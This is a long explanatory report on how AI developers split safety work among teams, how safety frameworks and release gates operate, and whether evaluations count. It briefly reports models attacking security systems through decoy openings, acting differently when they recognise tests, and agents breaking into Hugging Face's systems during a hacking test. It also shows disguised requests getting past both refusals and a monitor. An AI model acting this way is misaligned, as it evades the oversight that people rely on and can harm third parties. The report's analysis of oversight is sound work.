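# How AI developers divide safety work among teams, and whether safety commitments replace real evaluation

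## Safety commitments, evaluations and how to tell whether a test counts

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, called frontier models. They also employ people to work out what could go wrong. For example, a model might help a user make a weapon, or take harmful actions that nobody asked for. Researchers, testers, security engineers, product managers, policy staff and lawyers each handle part of this work, and they do not all want the same thing from a launch.

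The companies have also made safety commitments, which are public or internal promises to do, fund or refrain from something for the sake of safety. Many are promises to run evaluations, meaning tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its protections hold. It is unclear whether these promises lead to tests that could change a release, or whether companies now offer the promises and their paperwork instead of such tests.

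### Four kinds of safety work

"Safety" covers at least four activities at an AI developer, and a company can do a lot of one and very little of another. OpenAI did all four for Astra, a model with strong hacking abilities that it prepared for release in the summer of 2026.

Alignment research aims to make a model act as its developers intend. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes changes to Astra's training for this purpose, followed by a test with decoys. Researchers gave the model very hard hacking exercises and left it an opening to attack the surrounding security systems instead. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, pursued the decoys in 56% of these tests when it ran without its usual protections, while Astra pursued them in none.

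Tests for dangerous capabilities measure what someone with bad intentions could get the model to do. Experts had Astra work on a hardened web browser, and it found unknown flaws and chained them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. Its good behaviour around the decoys doesn't affect this result, because a well-behaved model can still do great damage if someone misuses it.

Safeguards limit the harm from an ability that the model already has. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse forbidden hacking requests. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get around that training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitoring and restricted access add protection. Security staff isolate the computers used to train the model and protect its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft.

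Policy work produces the company's rules and promises about which abilities it watches for, what it will do if it finds them, and what it tells governments and the public. Anthropic seems to divide safety work in a similar way. Its February 2026 safety roadmap has goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*.

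Only a capability test can show whether a model could help a stranger make a pathogen. Expanding the alignment team does not answer that question, though outsiders can mistake spending on one kind of safety work for progress on all of them.

### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual elements as evaluations, capability thresholds, security measures, and responses that range from restricted access to a pause in development. An if-then commitment connects these elements by stating that if a model turns out to have a certain ability, the developer will put certain protections in place before going further.

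One such rule in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concerns biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI worries that a model could give an amateur the help needed to make a known weapon, so it set a threshold called "High". A model reaches this threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help beyond what the tools available in 2021 could have provided. The framework defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background.

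OpenAI cannot directly test whether a model helps novices make biological weapons without asking novices to make them, so it uses substitute tests. Experts write questions on five stages of the process, from the first idea to the release of the agent, including how to troubleshoot the laboratory work. OpenAI decides in advance what level of performance would suggest that the model has crossed the "High" threshold. Its testers use the strongest settings and tools they have, and a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker may find a way around refusals. An internal committee then weighs the score alongside other evidence and judges whether the model has reached the threshold.

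If a model has reached the High threshold, OpenAI must secure it to a set standard, and must have working safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it. OpenAI says this rule guided it in June 2025, when its models were nearing the High threshold for biology and it announced stronger safeguards, more testing and extra security.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter ideal with paired thresholds. When a measure of risk reaches one level, a measure of control must reach another, and a developer that cannot achieve that level of control pauses. OpenAI's rule meets this ideal only in part. The company sets a target for how well each safeguard must work, but its overall standard, that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, requires judgement.

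The level above High is "Critical", for abilities that would open a new route to severe harm. At that level, the 2025 rule required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate protections. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from April 2025, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet said what those protections would be and had given no details of its capability tests.

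Other developers use other names for similar rules. Google DeepMind (2025) has "critical capability levels" and runs early-warning evaluations for them. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a package of protections called ASL-3 before Anthropic could deploy a model that had crossed a threshold. The documents also change often. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its own framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

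### A short history of the commitments

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would put their systems through internal and external security testing before release and protect unreleased model weights. The pledges were short and general, and set no thresholds. Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its framework to September 2023. The idea spread at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 developers from several countries promised to publish frameworks for their most capable models. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had done so.

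Two laws have since built on these voluntary documents. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework. In the EU, a developer can show compliance with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires it to give its framework to the EU's AI Office. Developers are still proposing new if-then rules. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI called on the leading developers to show they have adequate safeguards before crossing each further capability threshold, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*.

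### Four questions to ask of an evaluation

A developer can publish a framework and run every test in it without learning anything that could affect a release. The four questions below are meant to help identify such cases. They are this report's own, and no law or company framework uses them as a set.

1. Detection: could the evaluation detect the danger?
2. Timing: did it end before the decision?
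3. Consequence: could a bad result change the decision?
4. Outside check: can someone who does not gain from the release check it?

An evaluation is substantive if the answer to all four is yes.

How much a clean test result should lower the estimated risk depends on how reliably the test detects the dangerous ability. Suppose engineers think there is a one-in-five chance that a model has such an ability. If the test would detect it nine times in ten and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers that chance to about 2%. If the test would detect it only three times in ten, the chance is still about 15% after a clean result. Both results would look the same in a summary that reads "no dangerous capability found".

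A test's strength depends largely on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what users may later get out of a model. In a review of its first year under its framework, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of many answers, though it thought the risk of a large underestimate was low. A newer problem, reported by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is that models increasingly recognise some tasks as tests and behave differently in them than in ordinary use.

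Whether a test is done in time depends on the decision it is meant to inform. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to the public, with a safety review before each step. A test that ends a week before the public launch can inform the launch decision, but it is too late to inform the decision to let employees use the model. That earlier decision can be more important, because a model can cause harm before it has any customers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test.

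Whether a test has consequences depends on what the company would have done after a bad result, and a launch that follows a good result does not show this. Better evidence is a threshold that the company set beforehand and a person who had the power and time to hold the release. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks hedge major steps such as a pause with phrases like "may consider", and leave it unclear who has the final say. Executives with this discretion could either act on a bad result or ignore it, so outsiders cannot tell from the document what the company would have done.

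An outside check requires someone who has no stake in the launch and enough access to find mistakes. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised independent evaluations of a model's capabilities only if it judged that a release called for deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". Bengio and colleagues (2026) found no standardised external audits of how developers follow their frameworks, and no established way to validate, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. Later, in April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares in the company, the power to request an external review of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

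An invented case shows how to use the questions together. A company plans to release a model on 20 May. Under its framework it must run a biology test, and a score of 60% would trigger extra safeguards. In April its testers ask the model 50 questions. It answers 11 correctly (22%), gets 8 wrong and refuses the other 31. The release committee has the report by 6 May. A university laboratory with no stake in the company receives all the transcripts and confirms the count. The company then publishes the score in its system card, the report on tests and safeguards that comes out with a model, and has now done everything its framework requires.

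The evaluation passes on timing and on the outside check. It fails on detection because the company tested the version of the model that refuses. The model answered 19 questions and got 11 right, or 58%, and nobody knows how it would have done on the other 31 if a user had got past the refusals. The evaluation also fails on consequence. The sales team had promised customers the model for 20 May, and the extra safeguards would have taken two months to build. The committee could neither move the date nor restrict access, so a score of 90% would have led to the same launch. The university's involvement may reassure readers of the system card, but the university confirmed only that the results of a weak test were calculated correctly.

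### Broken, ineffective or a substitute

People who call a safety commitment empty may mean that the company broke it, that the company kept it but it achieved nothing, or that it displaced better testing. Each claim needs different evidence.

To show that a company broke a commitment, a critic has to compare what it promised with what it did, and Stelling and colleagues found the wording of many frameworks too vague for this. In 2025, for example, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical. It was still rewriting the document in August 2026, and on 1 September it announced that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. Even if no update had appeared by then, a critic would struggle to call this a breach, because OpenAI had only said what it expected to do.

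The invented company above kept its commitment but achieved nothing. To say the same of a real company, one has to check whether the test or safeguard lowered a risk or could have changed a decision, as well as whether the company complied. Companies often do not know this themselves. Bengio and colleagues (2025) cite an OECD analysis of 20 organisations, few of which systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real-world outcomes.

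Only displacement is substitution in the strict sense. Displacement and breach can occur independently, as one of Anthropic's lapses illustrates. Its first framework required it to repeat its evaluations every three months, and in 2024 it broke the letter of that commitment by finishing a round three days late. Anthropic says its testers used the extra days to improve their elicitation, which made the tests better. If that is right, rushing to meet the deadline would have kept the commitment but produced a worse evaluation. Anthropic then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work, though this also allows more time to pass between tests.

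Showing that a safety commitment has displaced better testing therefore requires a comparison with what the company would have done without it. For example, a team of testers might spend six weeks before each release probing a new model in whatever way seems promising. The company then adopts a framework whose fixed tests take up five of those weeks. If the free probing was more likely to find dangers and would have continued without the framework, the commitment has displaced better testing. If the company would otherwise have moved the testers to product work, the fixed tests are a gain, even if they are weak.

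To decide between these explanations, it could help to have records of staff time, plans for tests that a company later dropped, or a comparison with a similar developer that made no such commitment. Little of this evidence is public. Bengio and colleagues (2026) note that even policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test their models.

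## Who tests, who advises and who decides before a release

A test result can change a release only if it reaches someone with the authority to stop it. Outsiders rarely see how companies use that authority, but they can read the companies' rules about who holds it. The most important rules concern release gates, the points a model may not pass until a named person or body approves. Many of the people involved before a release only test the model or recommend a course of action, and an executive can overrule them.

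### OpenAI

OpenAI sets out who decides on releases in two documents, the Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026). The second explains how the company meets Californian and European law, and refers readers to an appendix of the first for details of deployment decisions. The rewrite of the Preparedness Framework was not among the posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* news page.

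A model starts in the research stage, where staff train and test it on isolated computers. Testers summarise what they learn about its dangerous abilities in a Capabilities Report, which goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of senior staff from several parts of the company. In the first version of the framework, from 2023, OpenAI gave the testing to a dedicated Preparedness team that reported regularly to the SAG. The 2026 document describes the tests at length but does not assign them to a team, though it mentions a Head of Preparedness. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026, and OpenAI disputes this.

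The SAG advises on whether the model has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. It receives a Safeguards Report to help it assess the safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the SAG can recommend approving the deployment, running more tests or strengthening the protections. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then accepts or rejects the advice and makes the final decision.

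The SAG can therefore advise on a launch but cannot stop it. If it asks for two more weeks of testing, leadership decides whether to delay the launch. The 2023 version explicitly allowed leadership to make the decision without the SAG's involvement.

The board is above leadership, and its Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and can demand reports. The board can stop a model by reversing a decision, but a launch does not need the committee's approval beforehand. The framework also does not require a launch to wait while the committee looks into a disagreement between the SAG and the chief executive. If the board learns of the disagreement a week after the launch, it can withdraw the model but cannot undo what people did with it during that week.

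OpenAI's threshold decision on Astra shows how fast the early steps can go. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and internal evaluations "over the past few days". Under the framework, leadership should reach this sort of conclusion on the SAG's advice. The announcement attributes it only to "us", so readers can't tell whether the SAG and leadership agreed.

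OpenAI's models must pass safety reviews before each new stage. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that its determinations in these reviews "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the board committee. This wording leaves open whether the SAG sees every case, and OpenAI did not say who conducts the review when the SAG does not.

Before a public launch, OpenAI also has to write down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make that reasoning fail. This record could give later staff a reason to reopen the decision. OpenAI puts the results of the risk assessment in a Safety and Security Model Report, which the European and Californian rules call for, and publishes details in a system card or similar report at launch.

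### Anthropic

Anthropic's process centres on the Risk Report. Version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from 8 July 2026, requires one every three to six months. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that a Risk Report goes further than a system card because it must assess the overall level of risk and give the company's reasons for continuing.

Anthropic's subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft the report. Other staff then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. Anthropic doesn't say what happens if they disagree.

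The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the Risk Report, the internal comments and the decision after the two executives have approved the report. But the board and the trust must both approve the report if Anthropic relies heavily on a marginal-risk argument, which is that its models add little danger because other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

Outside approval seems especially valuable in the situation the exception covers, since a company can use competitors' behaviour to justify almost anything. But somebody first has to judge that the argument played "a major role" in the decision, and Anthropic does not say who. The RSO generally decides how to interpret the policy, so the RSO may end up deciding whether the board and trust get a vote.

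Risk Reports do not come out with each new model, so most releases happen between reports. For these releases, the main check in the policy is the RSO, whose duties include approving "relevant model development or deployment decisions". If a new public model is significantly more capable than any Anthropic has publicly analysed, the company must also publish an analysis of the new model's risks, which it can do in a system card. The policy links this analysis to the deployment but does not require a particular person to read and approve it first.

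Before October 2024, the policy had the board approve evaluations in advance. Anthropic dropped this step because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to keep up. That reason is plausible, and a board of non-specialists might have added little to the design of a biology test. But the same management that decides on a release now also controls which tests inform the decision.

Staff who object have a clearer route at Anthropic than at the other companies. They can report a suspected breach of the policy, anonymously or by name, to the RSO or to at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate, protect the person from retaliation and update the board every quarter on all such reports. At least 200 employees also receive each Risk Report without redactions,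 which gives them the information they would need to object.

This channel is for breaches of the policy, though, and an engineer who thinks the RSO followed every step but reached the wrong conclusion has not found one. The engineer can comment on the draft Risk Report, but neither a comment nor a complaint obliges Anthropic to delay the release.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind gives committees more formal power over a release than OpenAI or Anthropic does. Under its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, when a model reaches a critical capability level, the company writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough for a particular use. It may make the model generally available only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" finds the case adequate.

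On paper this is a right to stop, but it is unclear who holds it. The February 2025 version listed the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council and Google's Trust and Compliance Council as examples of bodies that could approve the company's response to a warning from its tests. It did not specify which body would handle which decision, or how they would settle a disagreement. Google's technical reports on its Gemini models describe the Responsibility and Safety Council as a body that "informs release decisions", which sounds more like advice than approval.

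The Gemini reports are clearer about testing. Developers test their own work, and a group outside the development team runs separate "assurance evaluations" for use in release reviews. The developers learn the general findings but do not see the test prompts, which makes it harder for them to train the model, even by accident, to do well on these evaluations.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 gives the release decision to an unnamed "leadership team". Research and product teams review the remaining risk, with reviewers from other disciplines as needed. The leadership team can then approve the model, ask for more testing or require further safeguards. Meta also promises to stop development if it concludes that a model has reached the framework's highest risk level, so in principle the rules cover training as well as release.

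xAI took a different approach in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. It set some numerical limits for deployment, for example that a model must give dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK. It also assigned "risk owners" to deal with particular risks. A numerical limit leaves less room for argument than a phrase like "sufficiently minimize", but xAI did not name the person who would hold back a model that missed one.

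The table compares decision rights at the five companies. "Not stated" means the company's framework does not assign the role, though some companies may well have internal rules that do. The columns for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are based on their 2025 documents, and their arrangements may have changed since.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tests? | Internal testers, with no team named in the 2026 document | Internal subject-matter experts | Developers, plus a separate group for release reviews | Internal experts, sometimes with outsiders | Not stated |
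| Who writes the report? | Not stated | Internal subject-matter experts | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who can delay a release? | Leadership, or the board by reversing a decision; the SAG can only recommend it | The chief executive and RSO; also the board and trust if marginal risk plays a major role | A governance body, once a model reaches a critical capability level | The leadership team | Not stated |
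| Who decides? | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and RSO | "The appropriate corporate governance body" | The leadership team | Not stated |
| Who hears an objection? | A company process for raising concerns, with no recipient named in the framework | The RSO, another executive, or a board member if it concerns the RSO | Not stated | Not stated | An anonymous channel, with no recipient named |

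### The three lines model

Many banks and other large firms divide responsibility for risk using the "three lines" model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors last revised in 2020. The first line is the people who run the work and so create and manage its risks. The second line is specialists who set standards, monitor the first line and challenge it. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board. In a bank, a banker makes a loan, a risk officer enforces the lending limit, and an auditor later checks whether the risk officer enforced it.

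Jonas Schuett applied the model to AI developers in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023) and argued that it could help them find risks that nobody covers. None of the five companies describes its safety bodies in these terms in its framework, so deciding which line each body belongs to takes some judgement.

At OpenAI, the researchers who train a model and the product teams that launch it belong to the first line of defense. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) fits best in the second, because it challenges that work but doesn't run it. The people who test for dangerous capabilities also belong in the second line, unless they build the safeguards they test, in which case they are partly checking their own work. The board committee sits above all three lines.

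OpenAI's third line is hard to identify. The Frontier Governance Framework mentions "ongoing legal and compliance reviews", but legal and compliance staff usually belong to the second line. Auditors examine OpenAI's information security, and the company holds recognised security certifications. These auditors can check whether OpenAI controls access to model weights, but they would not normally check whether the SAG received a fair account of a biology test.

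Anthropic's experts do second-line work when they assess a model that other people built. The RSO is harder to classify. The officer oversees the policy and receives complaints, which are second-line tasks, but also approves deployments, and those decisions need checking too. Anthropic reduces this conflict by letting staff complain to other people as well.

For the third line, Anthropic promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out the policy but doesn't say who conducts them. About once a year, it also commissions an outside firm to check whether it followed the main procedures. Under the policy, this review will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could therefore confirm that the experts drafted a Risk Report and that the two executives approved it, without assessing the quality of the tests behind it.

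Google DeepMind's councils do second-line review and also have the power to decide. Its separate assurance testers are a good example of a second line because they have some distance from the developers and keep their own test material. Its framework gives no role to Google's internal auditors. Meta's leadership team and xAI's risk owners look like the first line, and neither company's framework describes an internal audit of safety decisions.

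The lack of a third line, the auditors, matters most when the first two lines agree. Suppose product managers and safety testers both want to launch on time, and they choose a test that the model is sure to pass. The chief executive and the board will see a passing result and no objections. An auditor with access to earlier drafts of the test could discover what happened, but only if someone has given the auditor that task.

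### Responsibility, reward and monitoring

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, 2024) proposes criteria for judging whether a framework is likely to work. One criterion, compliance, depends on whether a particular person is responsible for following the framework and has an incentive to do so, and whether anyone monitors the result.

Anthropic does well on responsibility because one officer's job includes carrying out the policy and making sure the work has enough resources. At OpenAI, the SAG oversees the framework and the chief executive decides. Within the group, OpenAI OpCo is responsible for complying with Californian law and OpenAI Ireland with European law. A regulator can tell from this which company to fine, but an employee can less easily tell which manager should have noticed a missing test. xAI's risk owners could meet the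 criterion if xAI gave each of them a clear area and enough authority.

All five companies do poorly on incentives. None of their frameworks ties anyone's pay or promotion to compliance. Anthropic's protection against retaliation removes a penalty for speaking up but does not reward it. Anthropic also concedes that work on its safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities", and hopes that publishing the goals will create enough pressure to meet them. That pressure falls on the company as a whole, and a product manager whose bonus depends on the launch date may feel little of it. Some companies may reward compliance through unpublished contracts or bonus plans.

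Monitoring is better, at least on paper. Anthropic has its yearly outside review and quarterly board updates. OpenAI assesses its Frontier Governance Framework at least every 12 months, and must draw up a plan to fix any failure to follow the EU's code of practice. Its legal department oversees changes to the framework. This suits a document that exists to satisfy the law, but lawyers may be worse at spotting technical flaws, such as a badly designed hacking test, than procedural ones, such as a missed deadline.

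### Decisions with a weak gate or none

The strictest rules apply to public releases of models that have crossed a threshold. Other decisions can be just as dangerous and often get less scrutiny.

OpenAI's 2025 rule on development applies only from the Critical threshold upwards, so a model at the High threshold can continue training without a decision under that rule. OpenAI came to see this as inadequate. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, it argued that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) continues. The company was then still writing the framework that would make this a rule.

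OpenAI can also stop training without such a rule. In August 2026 it was keeping advanced frontier training paused while it established alignment benchmarks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Such a pause can be as strict as a gate while it lasts, but unless a rule specifies who must approve the restart, the people who ordered the pause can also end it.

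Anthropic's policy sets no fixed checkpoints during training. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" development decisions, but the policy does not define "relevant." An earlier version required a full assessment whenever the effective computing power behind a model had grown fourfold, or after six months of accumulated improvements. Assessments now follow the Risk Report schedule.

Rules for internal use are also uneven. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers models that only employees use "in some cases", when there is a risk that a model could get around human oversight. If the remaining risk is acceptable, such a model "may be approved" for further development and internal use, but OpenAI does not name the approver. The safety reviews it described in November 2026 seem to close part of this gap. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety-case reviews to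 large internal deployments, but only for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

Anthropic can publish its analysis of an internal model well after employees start using it. Suppose a Risk Report published on 1 March covers Anthropic's models as of 1 February, and employees get a new model on 10 February. The report does not have to include that model. On 20 February, Anthropic determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage than anything it has analysed in public. It then has 30 days, until 22 March, to publish an analysis, and by that date employees will have used the model for 40 days. If Anthropic instead decides that the extra risk is not significant, it does not have to publish an analysis while the model stays inside the company. The next Risk Report must discuss whether past internal deployments of the riskier kind still seem reasonable. That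 may improve later decisions, but the review happens after the model has been deployed.

Some risks have no firm test that could block even a public release. OpenAI lists harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election, among the severe risks its framework covers, but it thinks monitoring after release generally deals with this risk better than testing beforehand. This view has some merit, since a political influence campaign depends on how many people use a model and for what. But it also means that a poor result on a manipulation test is unlikely to delay a launch. Updates to a model already on sale get a lighter check as well. OpenAI says it "may from time to time" run smaller evaluations when it releases an update.

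The companies also decide how their safety rules can be changed. OpenAI sends material changes to its Frontier Governance Framework to the board committee "for oversight" and publishes them with its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's board must approve every change to the Responsible Scaling Policy after consulting the trust. The board therefore has a firmer say over the policy's wording than over most of the models Anthropic releases under it.

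## How dividing the work leaves risks without an owner

Release gates work only if someone reports problems to a person who can act on them. Employees' reasons for speaking up or keeping quiet depend on what their part of the company wants from a launch.

Researchers who build models earn credit and job offers by making them more capable, for example by beating a hard benchmark. Product managers answer for launch dates, user numbers and revenue. Safety testers earn credit for finding flaws, but a serious flaw sets back everyone waiting to launch. Policy and communications staff look after the company's reputation. Lawyers try to limit its legal exposure, so they may prefer a short system card to a frank one that an opponent could quote in court. Developers rarely publish their bonus plans, so this paragraph describes the usual incentives of these jobs, which may differ at any particular company.

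Managers also affect incentives when they tell staff which work matters most. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked employees to cut back on "side quests" and focus on the core ChatGPT business, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. A safety study with no bearing on the next product could easily look like a side quest, though he may not have had safety research in mind.

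AI developers commonly pay staff partly in shares, so all these groups have one incentive in common. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reports that OpenAI recently bought back nearly $7 billion of its shares at a valuation of $852 billion, and that a public offering could value the company at up to $1 trillion. If the share count stayed the same, a holding worth $1 million at the lower valuation would be worth about $1.17 million at the higher one. A safety tester with such a holding gains from a smooth launch, just as a product manager does.

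Owning shares can also encourage caution, since a disaster before the offering could wipe out much of their value. But a disaster in any given month is unlikely, while the cost of a delay is immediate and visible. Much of the harm from a disaster would fall on people who own no shares, so the share price would not fully reflect it.

### Local rationality

Organisation theorists use the term "local rationality" for when a company splits a large problem into parts and each unit solves its own part sensibly, according to its own goals. Large companies can hardly work otherwise, because a biologist shouldn't have to design network security. But this approach works poorly for risks that fall between the parts or appear only when the parts are combined.

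Suppose a company has two protections against misuse. One team trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and another runs a monitor that flags dangerous conversations. Each team tests its protection on the same 1,000 attempts and stops 900, so each correctly reports a success rate of 90%. The 100 requests that got past the refusals all posed as questions from a vet, and the same disguise fooled the monitor, so all 100 get through. A manager who reads both reports might expect only 10 to get through, assuming that the monitor would catch 90 of the 100 requests that the refusals missed.

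Risks can also add up without anyone noticing. For example, five teams might each estimate a 2.5% chance of serious harm in their own area in the year after launch, at a company that accepts anything below 3% per area. If the five risks are independent, the chance of serious harm in at least one area is about 12%. Every team is within its limit, but the company has set no limit for the total. Anthropic's Risk Reports are one attempt to address this problem.

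A risk can be left without an owner even when everyone is careful and acts in good faith. An engineer who suspects a flaw in another team's work will get no credit for the time she spends on it, and may annoy colleagues whose help she needs next week. She may also reasonably assume that the other team has already noticed.

In July 2026 OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in a memo that because the company was training models faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, "we have bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) relays the memo from a report in *Wired*. A year earlier, a former employee complained to Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist who covers AI, that they could never really tell what OpenAI had promised on safety, whether it had kept the promise,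 or who was working on it.

### OpenAI's reorganisations

OpenAI has reorganized its safety work several times since 2023. That year it gave up looking for a new head of trust and safety and replaced the division with three groups, according to Techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023). Safety Systems worked on deploying models safely, Superalignment worked on how to align AI that would be more intelligent than people, and Preparedness assessed the dangers of the company's large general-purpose models.

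OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, reportedly without ever giving it the computing power it had promised. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the same month. Leike said publicly that OpenAI's safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In July, OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, the head of Preparedness, to research on AI reasoning, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced him.

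Other researchers working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the broadly capable AI that OpenAI is trying to build, were leaving around this time. Fortune (2024) quoted a spokesperson who said the company was proud of its safety record and considered "rigorous debate" about the risks crucial.

In October 2024, OpenAI also disbanded its AGI Readiness team and moved the team's work into other departments. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned that month after more than six years at the company. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI. He said he left partly because of limits on what he could publish.

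By April 2025 Candela had left Preparedness too, to work on healthcare applications. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared preparedness work, covering capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. The company had consolidated governance of this work under the Safety Advisory Group, which Sandhini Agarwal chaired for a rotating one-year term.

In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which Gizmodo describes as the apparent successor to Superalignment. Mission Alignment's leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist" and resigned in early July. The Italian news agency Adnkronos reports in *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* that Dylan Scandinaro joined from Anthropic, also in February, to lead Preparedness. He was at least the third person to hold the job in less than three years.

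The largest change came in July 2026, when OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one manager. Mia Glaese, who had been head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left the company, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis, reporting to Glaese. Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Heidecke's work had included model alignment and preparedness evaluations, and that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed safety under a research lead.

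Agarwal also left that month, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Her one-year term at the Safety Advisory Group should have ended by then, so her departure may not have left the group without a chair. But the company lost someone who had once decided which protections a model needed.

The *Financial Times* then reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. By its account, senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with different people responsible for biology and for cybersecurity. Scandinaro stayed at the company to work on AI systems that improve themselves.

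OpenAI rejected the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told several outlets. The company said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain as head of safety. Constantin had covered the *Financial Times* story for The Next Web without first asking OpenAI for comment. She later added the company's reply to her article and said she should have asked. At that point, the *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report.

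Despite the word "disbanded," both accounts describe senior people who are each responsible for one subject. They disagree about whether these people still make up a team. Constantin's original article argued that no single team now had the whole picture. OpenAI's reply at least identifies a person, Jain, who could assemble it, but leaves open whether she has staff for that task, which she would have to do alongside the rest of her job.

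The break in July may also have been less sharp than the *Financial Times* story implied, because OpenAI had described preparedness work as spread across several teams 15 months earlier. That earlier description also makes the denial less reassuring, since a company can keep a team's name long after moving much of its work elsewhere. It would help to know who combines the findings on biology, hacking and self-improvement before they reach the Safety Advisory Group, and whether that person can order more tests.

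OpenAI's reasons for the change are also open to interpretation. Engadget reports that the company described it as part of "streamlining" before the public offering. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said more advanced models needed "more robust" safeguards and that the restructuring would bring research, safety, security and model development closer together. Both reasons could be true, since a merger can save money and also put safety staff closer to the models.

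### A separate team or staff inside the research groups

Companies usually keep safety staff separate from research staff to protect their independence. Testers who report to a head of research depend on that person for pay, promotion and computing time, so they have a reason to soften findings that would make the research look bad. Glaese is now responsible for both safety and research at OpenAI. If a safety test could delay training, she can settle the conflict herself, and the chief executive may hear only how she settled it. A separate head of safety would have to argue the matter with the head of research in front of someone more senior. The Safety Advisory Group reduces this problem because its members come from several parts of the company, but it can only consider disagreements that reach it.

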